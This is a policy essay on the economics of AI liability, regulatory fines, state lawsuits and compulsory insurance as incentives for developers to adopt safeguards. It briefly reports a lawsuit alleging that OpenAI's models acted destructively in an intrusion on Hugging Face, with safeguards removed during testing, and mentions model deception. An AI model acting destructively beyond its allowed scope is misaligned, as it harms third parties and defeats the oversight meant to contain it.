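In a second article that year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell considers a regulator that can't tell risky companies from safer ones and has to set one standard for all. Suppose a second developer's model has only a 0.3% chance a year of causing the $50 billion accident, and the same safeguards would cut this to 0.12%. They would prevent $90 million in expected harm, which is less than they cost. Requiring them of both developers would cost $400 million and prevent $390 million in expected harm, so the regulator would do slightly better to require them of neither. If each developer had $50 billion in assets, strict liability would lead only the riskier one to buy the safeguards.

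Shavell proposes using both regulation and liability. The regulator sets a standard lower than it would choose if nobody could sue, and liability leads the riskier companies to go beyond it. But a risky company with few assets will probably only meet the standard.

*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which companies face negligence claims but don't know how much care a court will demand. If they are very unsure, they may take too little care, and a legal minimum corrects this. The minimum should again be lower than it would be without liability. AI developers are unsure how much care courts will demand, since no chatbot case appears to have reached a verdict.

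### Fines under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act caps the fine for each type of violation at a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher.

| Violation | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses, such as harmful manipulation of vulnerable people | €35 million or 7% | National authorities |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | National authorities |
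| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | National authorities |
| Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | European Commission |

For the violations that national authorities enforce, small companies face the lower of the two amounts.

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, matter most to developers. Providers of the most capable models have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes or take the model off the European market. A developer that refuses to cooperate can be fined for that alone. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

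These powers took effect in August 2026. Axios reports that the EU has also begun enforcing rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI and on labelling AI-generated content. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due to start in August, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 or later. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine over a general-purpose model by early December 2026.

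A fine imposed in 2026 depends on turnover in 2025. Alphabet and Meta published their 2025 turnover, and press reports put OpenAI's at about $13 billion.

| Company | Revenue in 2025 | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $403 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Meta | $201 billion | $6.0 billion |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion | About $390 million |

Even the maximum fine for OpenAI is more than the $220 million needed in the running example. A yearly fine of $390 million would close the gap if the Commission detected the omission at least 28% of the time. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a startup with almost no revenue would face a fine of at most €15 million, which is far too little.

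The maximum fine is also too low to make developers take very expensive precautions. In the earlier example, owners with $300 billion at stake refused to spend $5 billion a year on a precaution against an accident that could kill a million people, because under strict liability the precaution was worth only $1.8 billion a year to them. If the regulator caught them half the time, closing that $3.2 billion gap would take a yearly fine of $6.4 billion, about 16 times OpenAI's maximum. The Commission's power to withdraw a model may be the stronger threat, because losing the European market could cost a developer more than the fine.

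Regulators can struggle to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in Europe. France, Italy and Greece each fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 for breaking privacy law, and the Dutch regulator fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had no establishment in the EU and argued that European law didn't apply to it. The regulators have had great trouble collecting the fines. The largest AI developers have European offices and customers, so ignoring a fine would be much harder for them.

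### State penalties in the United States

Japan has no comparable fines, and in the United States they come mainly from the states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies three states with laws on the most powerful models: California, New York and Illinois. These laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it.

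New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature passed maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul agreed to sign the bill in December 2025 if lawmakers weakened it, and the maximums fell to $1 million and $3 million.

If a regulator detected a $1 million violation half the time, the expected penalty would be $500,000, compared with the $110 million needed to make the safeguards worth buying for the developer in the running example. Leaving them out would have to count as about 220 separate violations a year to reach that amount. SB 53 also doesn't directly require the safeguards. It penalises a developer for breaking its own published plan, so a developer can reduce its exposure to penalties by promising less. The law may influence developers more through the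 information it gives courts and customers than through its penalties. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out the law to affect AI governance in other states and abroad.

### States that sue

State attorneys general can seek much larger sums under older laws. On 16 November 2026 the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion under the state's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances, which are conditions that endanger the community at large. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed safeguards while testing them, and misled the public about how well it was containing them.

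California is seeking civil penalties, a court order to change how OpenAI works, and any profits the company made from the practices the state objects to, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the hack.

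California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can count each misleading statement to the public as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A $220 million penalty against an AI developer would require 88,000 violations at the maximum rate, a small number for a company with a billion users. It is unclear how a court would count violations in the OpenAI case.

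The nuisance claim could make a company pay to remove a danger before it injures more people. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to Californian cities and counties after a long nuisance case over lead paint, mostly to remove the paint from old homes. The equivalent for OpenAI might be an order to isolate its tests properly. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General says the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". This is close to the economists' argument about externalities.

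A month earlier, on 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix say that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they weren't, particularly for children. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

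A company can respond to a suit over misleading safety claims by making its product safer or, much more cheaply, by making fewer such claims. Iowa's count and California's nuisance claim target safety more directly, because a company couldn't resolve them by changing its advertising.

Public suits can still cover some of the harms that private claims miss. A state doesn't need to find a victim with a large loss or persuade a court to certify a class. Arbitration clauses in a company's terms of service generally don't bind the state either. The sums can also be large, as they were for Volkswagen.

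### Proposals in Congress

Three bills before Congress would create a federal regulator for the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December.

| Bill | Main approach |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations by independent organisations, and a licence before an advanced model's release |
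| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies, binding standards, and liability to third parties |

All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) includes civil penalties for violations but gives no amounts.

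The evaluators may matter as much as the penalties. If embedding them in the company raised the chance of detection from 50% to 90%, the fine needed in the running example would fall from $220 million to about $122 million.

The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably use this clause, but a criminal's victims might not be able to if the model did what the criminal asked. If the clause means strict liability, it would help people who can't prove that a developer was careless. It wouldn't by itself make the $15 billion developer buy the safeguards, because they cost that developer more than they save it under either liability rule. The act-based penalties would have to provide the remaining incentive.

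Other proposals focus on lawsuits. In October Representative Lori Trahan, who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

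Some federal drafts would weaken state enforcement. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a draft in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. If a federal law removed state penalties before its own took effect, developers would temporarily face less pressure than they do now.

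Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The $50 billion accident is well above that threshold, but the $100 million accidents that might give warning of it could fall below the threshold. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and may make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

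### France's penalty for profitable wrongdoing

A French law of 30 April 2025 added Article 1254 to the Civil Code, which lets courts impose a civil penalty, on top of compensation, on a business that deliberately breaks a legal or contractual duty in order to make an improper gain or saving. The breach must have harmed several people in a similar situation. For a company, the penalty can be up to five times the profit it made from the breach. Only the public prosecutor can request the penalty in the civil courts, and only the government can in the administrative courts. The money goes to a fund that finances group actions rather than to victims, and companies can't insure against the penalty.

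Public fines fit a compensation-only system better than punitive damages do. The German and Japanese supreme courts objected to punitive damages because they considered punishment the state's role. In France, the state requests the penalty, and victims don't receive it.

Suppose French law required the safeguards in the running example. A developer that deliberately left them out for a year would save $200 million, so the penalty could reach $1 billion. The developer couldn't pay this after the $50 billion accident, because it would already be bankrupt. But it could pay after one of the $100 million accidents that the same weakness causes. Without the safeguards, the chance of such an accident is 10% a year, so if courts always imposed the maximum, the expected penalty would be $100 million a year. The safeguards already save the developer an expected $96 million a year in damages for large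 and small accidents. With the penalty, they would save it $196 million a year, just short of their $200 million cost. If the accident came after two years without safeguards, the saving from leaving them out would be $400 million and the penalty could reach $2 billion.

In practice the penalty will probably do less than this. A prosecutor has to prove that the company broke its duty on purpose and for money, so ordinary carelessness isn't covered. The penalty also doesn't apply when a developer skips a precaution that no law or contract required, so for new risks it depends on regulators writing a rule first.

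### What regulators can find out

The fine in the running example assumes that the regulator detects missing safeguards half the time, which may be optimistic for AI. After opening a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, California still had to serve a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The later complaint alleges that the company responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, but either way, the state learned of the intrusion after the fact.

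In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that lawmakers and the public lack meaningful insight into what unreleased models can do. They asked for mandatory independent audits. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since told leading developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December. These audits could help, but an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to report a problem that would delay a launch.

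Rules also go out of date. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, by which time developers would have replaced their models several times. The EU and California identify the most powerful models largely by thresholds for the computing used to train them. These thresholds may miss models that developers make more capable by letting them reason for longer after training. Regulators can update thresholds faster than legislatures can rewrite laws, but usually not as fast as developers release models.

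A detailed rule can even make safety worse if companies meet it with money they would otherwise have spent on reducing a greater danger. For example, if the law requires a particular test for help with biological weapons, a developer might assign staff to it who had been addressing deception in a model. Liability doesn't have this problem as long as the developer can pay, because it has to pay for whatever goes wrong.

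### When compliance becomes a defence

Developers that follow the rules may argue in court that they were careful enough. American courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. A federal law can also block lawsuits altogether. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure. The Supreme Court held that the patient couldn't bring his claims under state law, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before it went on sale. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost part of her arm keep her award against a drug company, although the same agency had approved the drug's label. The Court ruled differently because Congress had expressly protected approved devices but not drugs.

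An AI licensing law could follow either model. If a licence protected developers from lawsuits, liability would give them no reason to exceed the regulator's standard. A developer with $50 billion in assets would buy the $200 million safeguards under strict liability, but with this protection it could skip them if the licence didn't require them. Shavell's combination of a modest standard and liability would then fail, because developers would face only the standard.

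The EU has a milder version of the problem. When the Commission sets a fine for a general-purpose model, it must consider any commitments the developer made under a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. Victims can still sue a developer that signed, but a German court might well see compliance with the code as a sign of reasonable care.

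### Evidence from workplaces and factories

Studies of workplace and environmental enforcement provide some evidence that inspections and fines work. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 businesses that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that had been eligible. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than the comparisons between states, though the study measures the effect of an inspection as a whole, including any advice the inspector gave.

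The effect may not last or carry over to other places. Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, found that federal and state inspections that ended in a penalty reduced serious injuries at the inspected factory by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91, and only 1% in 1992–98. The last figure could easily be due to chance.

A fine can also deter companies that didn't receive it. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds, almost entirely because other mills took the regulator more seriously. Warnings without a fine had no detectable effect.

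Publicity may deter violations more than the fine does. From 2009 the federal workplace safety agency issued a press release when a company's penalties exceeded a threshold, usually $40,000. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened after penalties just above and just below the threshold. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. These penalties were tiny for a large company, so a $1 million penalty under SB 53 might also influence developers more than its size suggests.

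AI developers already get a lot of bad publicity, though, and one more headline about OpenAI may not deter its competitors much. The inspectors in these studies also had an easier job, because they could recognize an unguarded machine or an illegal discharge. An inspector at an AI company may see the same unexplained test result as the engineers and understand it no better than they do.

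## Compulsory insurance, reserves and government backing

Some scholars want the law to require AI developers to carry liability insurance because insurers, unlike government inspectors, lose their own money if they misjudge the risk. Insurers may still understand a strange test result no better than inspectors do. If the premium follows the risk, a developer pays for some of the expected harm every year, including harm it could never pay for after an accident.

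### What a premium adds

In the running example, a strictly liable developer with $15 billion in assets saves $90 million a year by buying the $200 million safeguards. Suppose the law makes it carry $5 billion of cover on top of those assets, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. Without the safeguards, the premium is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million a year. With them, it is 0.4%, or $20 million. The safeguards now save the developer $120 million a year in total, which is still less than they cost.

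| Cover on top of $15 billion in assets | Premium without safeguards | Premium with safeguards | What the safeguards save the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $90 million |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $20 million | $120 million |
| $18.3 billion | $183 million | $73 million | $200 million |
| $35 billion | $350 million | $140 million | $300 million |

The developer breaks even only when its assets and insurance cover together reach about $33.3 billion. Under a negligence rule, the threshold is again $20 billion if courts never make mistakes, because a careful developer would pay no premium.

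Insurance can also keep a harmful product off the market. With $35 billion of cover, the developer would expect to pay $400 million a year for safeguards, premiums and its own losses. The model earns only $300 million, so the developer wouldn't release it.

The law has to require this cover. It pays out only after the developer has lost everything, so a developer that bought it voluntarily would be paying to protect only the victims. Compulsory cover doesn't depend on punitive damages, and Germany and Japan already make drivers carry liability insurance.

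If the insurer charges $50 million whether or not the developer has the safeguards, the safeguards still save the developer only $90 million. Such a policy can also weaken the incentive to prevent smaller accidents. Suppose it covers the first $5 billion of any loss instead of the last $5 billion. An uninsured developer would pay for a $4 billion accident itself, but an insured developer would pay only the premium, which it owes anyway. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard.

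Insurance also can't make up for claims that victims never bring or can't prove, because an insurer bases its premiums on the damages it expects to pay. If victims could collect only half their losses, the safeguards would be worth $150 million a year to the developer even with $35 billion of cover.

### Oil wells in Texas

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas made oil and gas producers insure against environmental damage. Companies have to plug a well when they finish with it, because an unplugged well may contaminate groundwater. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Many Texas producers could hardly afford this, since about 60% of the state's producers had revenue of $250,000 a year or less. A company that went bankrupt could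 leave its unplugged wells to the state.

A 2001 law required producers to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. From March 2002, each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose when to comply. This let Boomhower compare producers that already had to comply with similar ones that didn't yet. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums according to a producer's finances and safety record.

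The share of producers leaving the industry each year rose from about 10% to 16%. Among the smallest fifth, it rose from 16.5% in 2001 to 28.3% in 2002, while among the largest fifth it stayed at about 7%. These figures come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Output fell by about 5% among the smallest four-fifths of producers, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

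The number of wells that departing companies abandoned fell from about 16 a month to about three. Rule violations fell by about 23%. The improvement in water protection came from small producers, while large ones hardly changed.

The required bonds were small. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that Texas companies posting bonds for individual wells put up $2 per foot of depth, while the regulator estimated in 2024 that plugging cost about $16 a foot on average. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho found that bonds were below the average cost of plugging abandoned wells in 11 of 13 states. A small bond requirement can evidently drive out some of the worst companies, but taxpayers still pay most of the plugging cost when a company fails.

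The Texas experience applies better to AI startups and small deployers than to Alphabet or Microsoft. Insurers there dealt with thousands of similar companies and a well-understood danger, whereas an AI insurer would have a handful of large clients and almost no history of accidents. In addition, driving a small AI company out of business improves safety only if a more careful company takes over its work.

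### When insurers make their clients safer

In 2025 Trout examined when insurers reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. This depends on how weak a company's incentives are without insurance, and on whether the insurer is able and motivated to strengthen them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company didn't fund the research.

Insurers can inspect their clients, charge careful ones less and refuse to cover others. Cyber insurers often insist on multi-factor authentication. American car insurers ran crash tests long before the government did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. But an insurer can reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information, and that insurers coached employers on how to avoid discrimination suits rather than how to prevent discrimination. Strict liability gives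 insurers less opportunity to do this, because hiding evidence of carelessness doesn't help a company that must pay whether or not it was careless.

The effect of insurance on safety also depends on the size of the risk. In the studies Trout reviews, insurance sometimes increased small, frequent pollution but tended to reduce rare, serious accidents such as oil spills. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million.

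| What helps insurers reduce risk | Does it apply to leading AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Victims are strangers, so customers exert little pressure | Yes, for many catastrophes |
| There are only a few large clients | Yes |
| Clients tend to underestimate rare disasters | Probably |
| Past losses show what to charge | Hardly at all |
| The law and the technology change slowly | No |
| The insurer has its own experts | Not yet, since most work for developers |

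Insurers can sometimes estimate a risk reasonably well without a record of past accidents. A 1981 study of nuclear premiums found that insurers were allowing for one serious reactor accident every 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated one every 20,000 years, and later analysis of actual incidents showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism cover in standard business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. The price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they recognise, even with little data, but not one they haven't thought of. They might therefore charge a sensible amount to cover AI-assisted cyberattacks but nothing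 for a kind of failure nobody has imagined.

### A narrow requirement

Trout opposes making many AI companies buy policies of around $100 million. Insurers would exclude catastrophes from such policies, and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion each for specified catastrophes, and ban captives.

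Insurers probably wouldn't offer policies much above $500 million without pressure. Trout wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. To push them to do so, the government would threaten to force insurers to pool their money and provide the cover at a higher price. A mutual could borrow developers' engineers and fund safety research that all its members would use. One drawback is that developers would own the insurer meant to check them.

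In the running example, $2 billion of cover priced at the expected payout would add only $12 million a year to what the safeguards save the developer. The actual premium would probably be much higher. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit even for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, the premium would be $200 million. If the insurer reduced it by 60% for a developer with the safeguards, the safeguards would save $210 million a year in all, enough for the developer to buy them. At 6%, with the same discount, they would save $162 million, which wouldn't be enough. But insurers charge this much because they are so unsure of the risk, and they may not offer a 60% discount for precautions they can't properly assess. The incentive to adopt the safeguards would then have to come mostly from inspections and conditions on the policy.

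### What insurers offered in 2026

Insurers have mostly been moving away from AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers' preparations in July to exclude them. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies by November.

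Many other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. Courts tend to favour the customer when a policy is ambiguous, which gives insurers a reason to write explicit exclusions. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over these exclusions too.

Developers' insurance cover seems small compared with the harms at issue. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. In the running example, $300 million of cover would add less than $2 million a year to what the safeguards save. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also warns investors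 in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the US government should help build a market for AI insurance, mainly so that businesses will feel able to use AI. Cheap cover would serve that aim, but it would do less for safety if companies paid the same premium however careful they were.

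### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar shortage of insurance when it began licensing commercial nuclear plants. Electricity companies largely refused to build them without affordable cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made cover compulsory and capped operators' liability, and insurers formed a pool to provide the policies. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes two main layers of compensation for victims.

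| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The site's private insurer | $500 million |
| Second | All operators, up to $158 million for each reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge on the second layer | All operators, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Beyond that | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | No set amount |

Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident, even if it happened at someone else's plant, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. Suppose five AI developers each had to contribute $4 billion after a disaster caused by any of them. If the other four had no safeguards, a developer would expect to pay $160 million a year for their accidents. If those four all had safeguards, it would expect to pay $64 million a year, so it would have good reason to press its rivals to buy safeguards.

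Nuclear operators police one another through an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes how this body once got a chief executive dismissed by passing unheeded warnings to the company's board and the government regulator. The insurers' pool also sends engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find.

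Nuclear power is the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries that *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) examines, though the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. A reactor accident is also easier to recognise. Tran points out that an insurer and a developer could disagree about what counts as an "AI incident".

### Whether a ceiling subsidises risk

A cap on liability makes insurance affordable by leaving others to bear the largest losses. In the running example, if the law capped a developer's liability at $20 billion, victims or taxpayers would bear the other $30 billion, an expected loss of $300 million a year without the safeguards. The American nuclear fund leaves a similar gap, since the Fukushima accident cost about ten times what the whole fund could provide.

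Trout replies that a developer's assets already limit what it can pay, so a liability ceiling well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, makes the developer responsible for more than it is now. Trout doubts that a ceiling far above $200 billion would lead to more care, and thinks it would mainly lead companies to develop less AI.

This reply works for the developer with $15 billion, but a low ceiling could weaken the incentive for a richer one. For a strictly liable developer with $50 billion in assets, a $20 billion ceiling would cut the annual savings from the safeguards from $300 million to $120 million, and the developer would stop buying them. The largest developers have hundreds of billions of dollars, so a ceiling above their assets would far exceed the roughly $20 billion of commercial insurance that Trout thinks a company could buy.

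Trout also wants liability to be exclusive, so that victims of a catastrophe could sue only the developer. Several insurers would then not have to set money aside for the same accident. But a company that put a model in charge of a chemical plant would have less reason to supervise the model.

### Government as the last insurer

Trout proposes that the government insure harms too large for private insurers and charge developers a fee each time they train a model using more than a set amount of computing power. The fee would rise with the estimated risk, so it would work like a tax on risk. Because developers would pay in advance, the fee could strengthen their incentive to prevent even a disaster that would leave nobody to claim compensation.

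If the government covered the last $35 billion of losses from the accident in the running example, an accurate fee would be $350 million a year without the safeguards and $140 million with them. The lower fee and the reduction in the developer's own expected losses would together save it the full $300 million a year. If officials estimated only half the true risk in both cases, the safeguards would save the developer $195 million a year, slightly less than they cost.

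Trout would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. Respondents would say how likely various disasters were and predict how other people would answer. They would earn a bonus if their own answer was more common than the group had predicted. For example, if 30% of respondents put a risk above 1 in 200, but the average prediction was that only 15% would, those 30% would get the bonus. People usually expect their own opinion to be more common than others expect it to be, so an honest answer gives them the best chance of a bonus if most other respondents are honest too.

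Developers would still be tempted to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, ensuring that independent experts far outnumber developers, and fining anyone who colludes.

The fees could fund safety research, with more public money going to projects that several developers support. Under the matching formula Trout recommends, ten developers giving $1 million each would bring a project's total to $100 million, while a project that received $10 million from a single developer would get no public money.

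Trout criticises the fees that the US government charged nuclear operators for its backing, because they depended only on a plant's power output, so operators couldn't lower them by running the plant more safely. Trout's own proposal risks a similar problem. The fee would rise with the computing power used in training, and in the suggested survey, experts would estimate how likely a disaster is at a given level of computing power. Unless the experts also judge each developer's precautions, the developer in the running example would pay the same fee with or without the safeguards, and would skip them.

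### Reserves, bonds and shareholders

Instead of requiring insurance, the law could require a developer to hold enough assets to pay for the harm it might cause. With $33.3 billion in assets, the strictly liable developer would break even on the safeguards, and no insurer would have to assess them. This helps when outsiders can't tell which precautions work.

Holding so much money could be expensive, though. Keeping another $18.3 billion in safe assets would cost the developer about $550 million a year if it gave up a 3% return. Insurance for the same amount would cost a developer with the safeguards $73 million if the premium equalled the expected payout. A large asset requirement would also keep out startups, including careful ones.

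Trout finds that economists' models conflict on whether asset requirements or compulsory insurance works better. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) suggests that asset requirements may do better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is. Kim and Koh (2019) suggest that insurance may do better when the company mainly controls how much damage an accident does. In the running example, the safeguards make the accident less likely and the emergency shutdown system makes it less severe, so a developer may need incentives to buy both.

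A bond is a guarantor's promise to pay if the company doesn't. The guarantor can usually claim the money back from the company, which reduces moral hazard as long as the company stays solvent. Bonds suit costs that are fairly predictable, such as plugging a well. Setting the size of a bond is much harder for a model that might cause no damage or $50 billion of it.

The law could also make shareholders pay what the company can't. After the $50 billion accident, a shareholder who owned a tenth of the $15 billion developer would owe $3.5 billion, a tenth of the unpaid $35 billion. If all the shareholders could pay, the safeguards would again be worth $300 million a year to them. Akey and Appel's pollution study suggests that this kind of liability affects how companies behave, since plants polluted more after their parent companies gained protection from clean-up costs.

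Wealthy shareholders might respond to unlimited liability by selling their shares to people with less wealth, or by holding them through companies with few assets. A cap on shareholders' liability would make the rule easier to enforce. Until the 1930s, shareholders in American national banks could owe up to the face value of their shares if the bank failed, on top of losing their investment. A similar rule for AI would most affect developers partly owned by companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which could pay billions of dollars more. It would have little effect on a startup whose founders have all their money in its shares.
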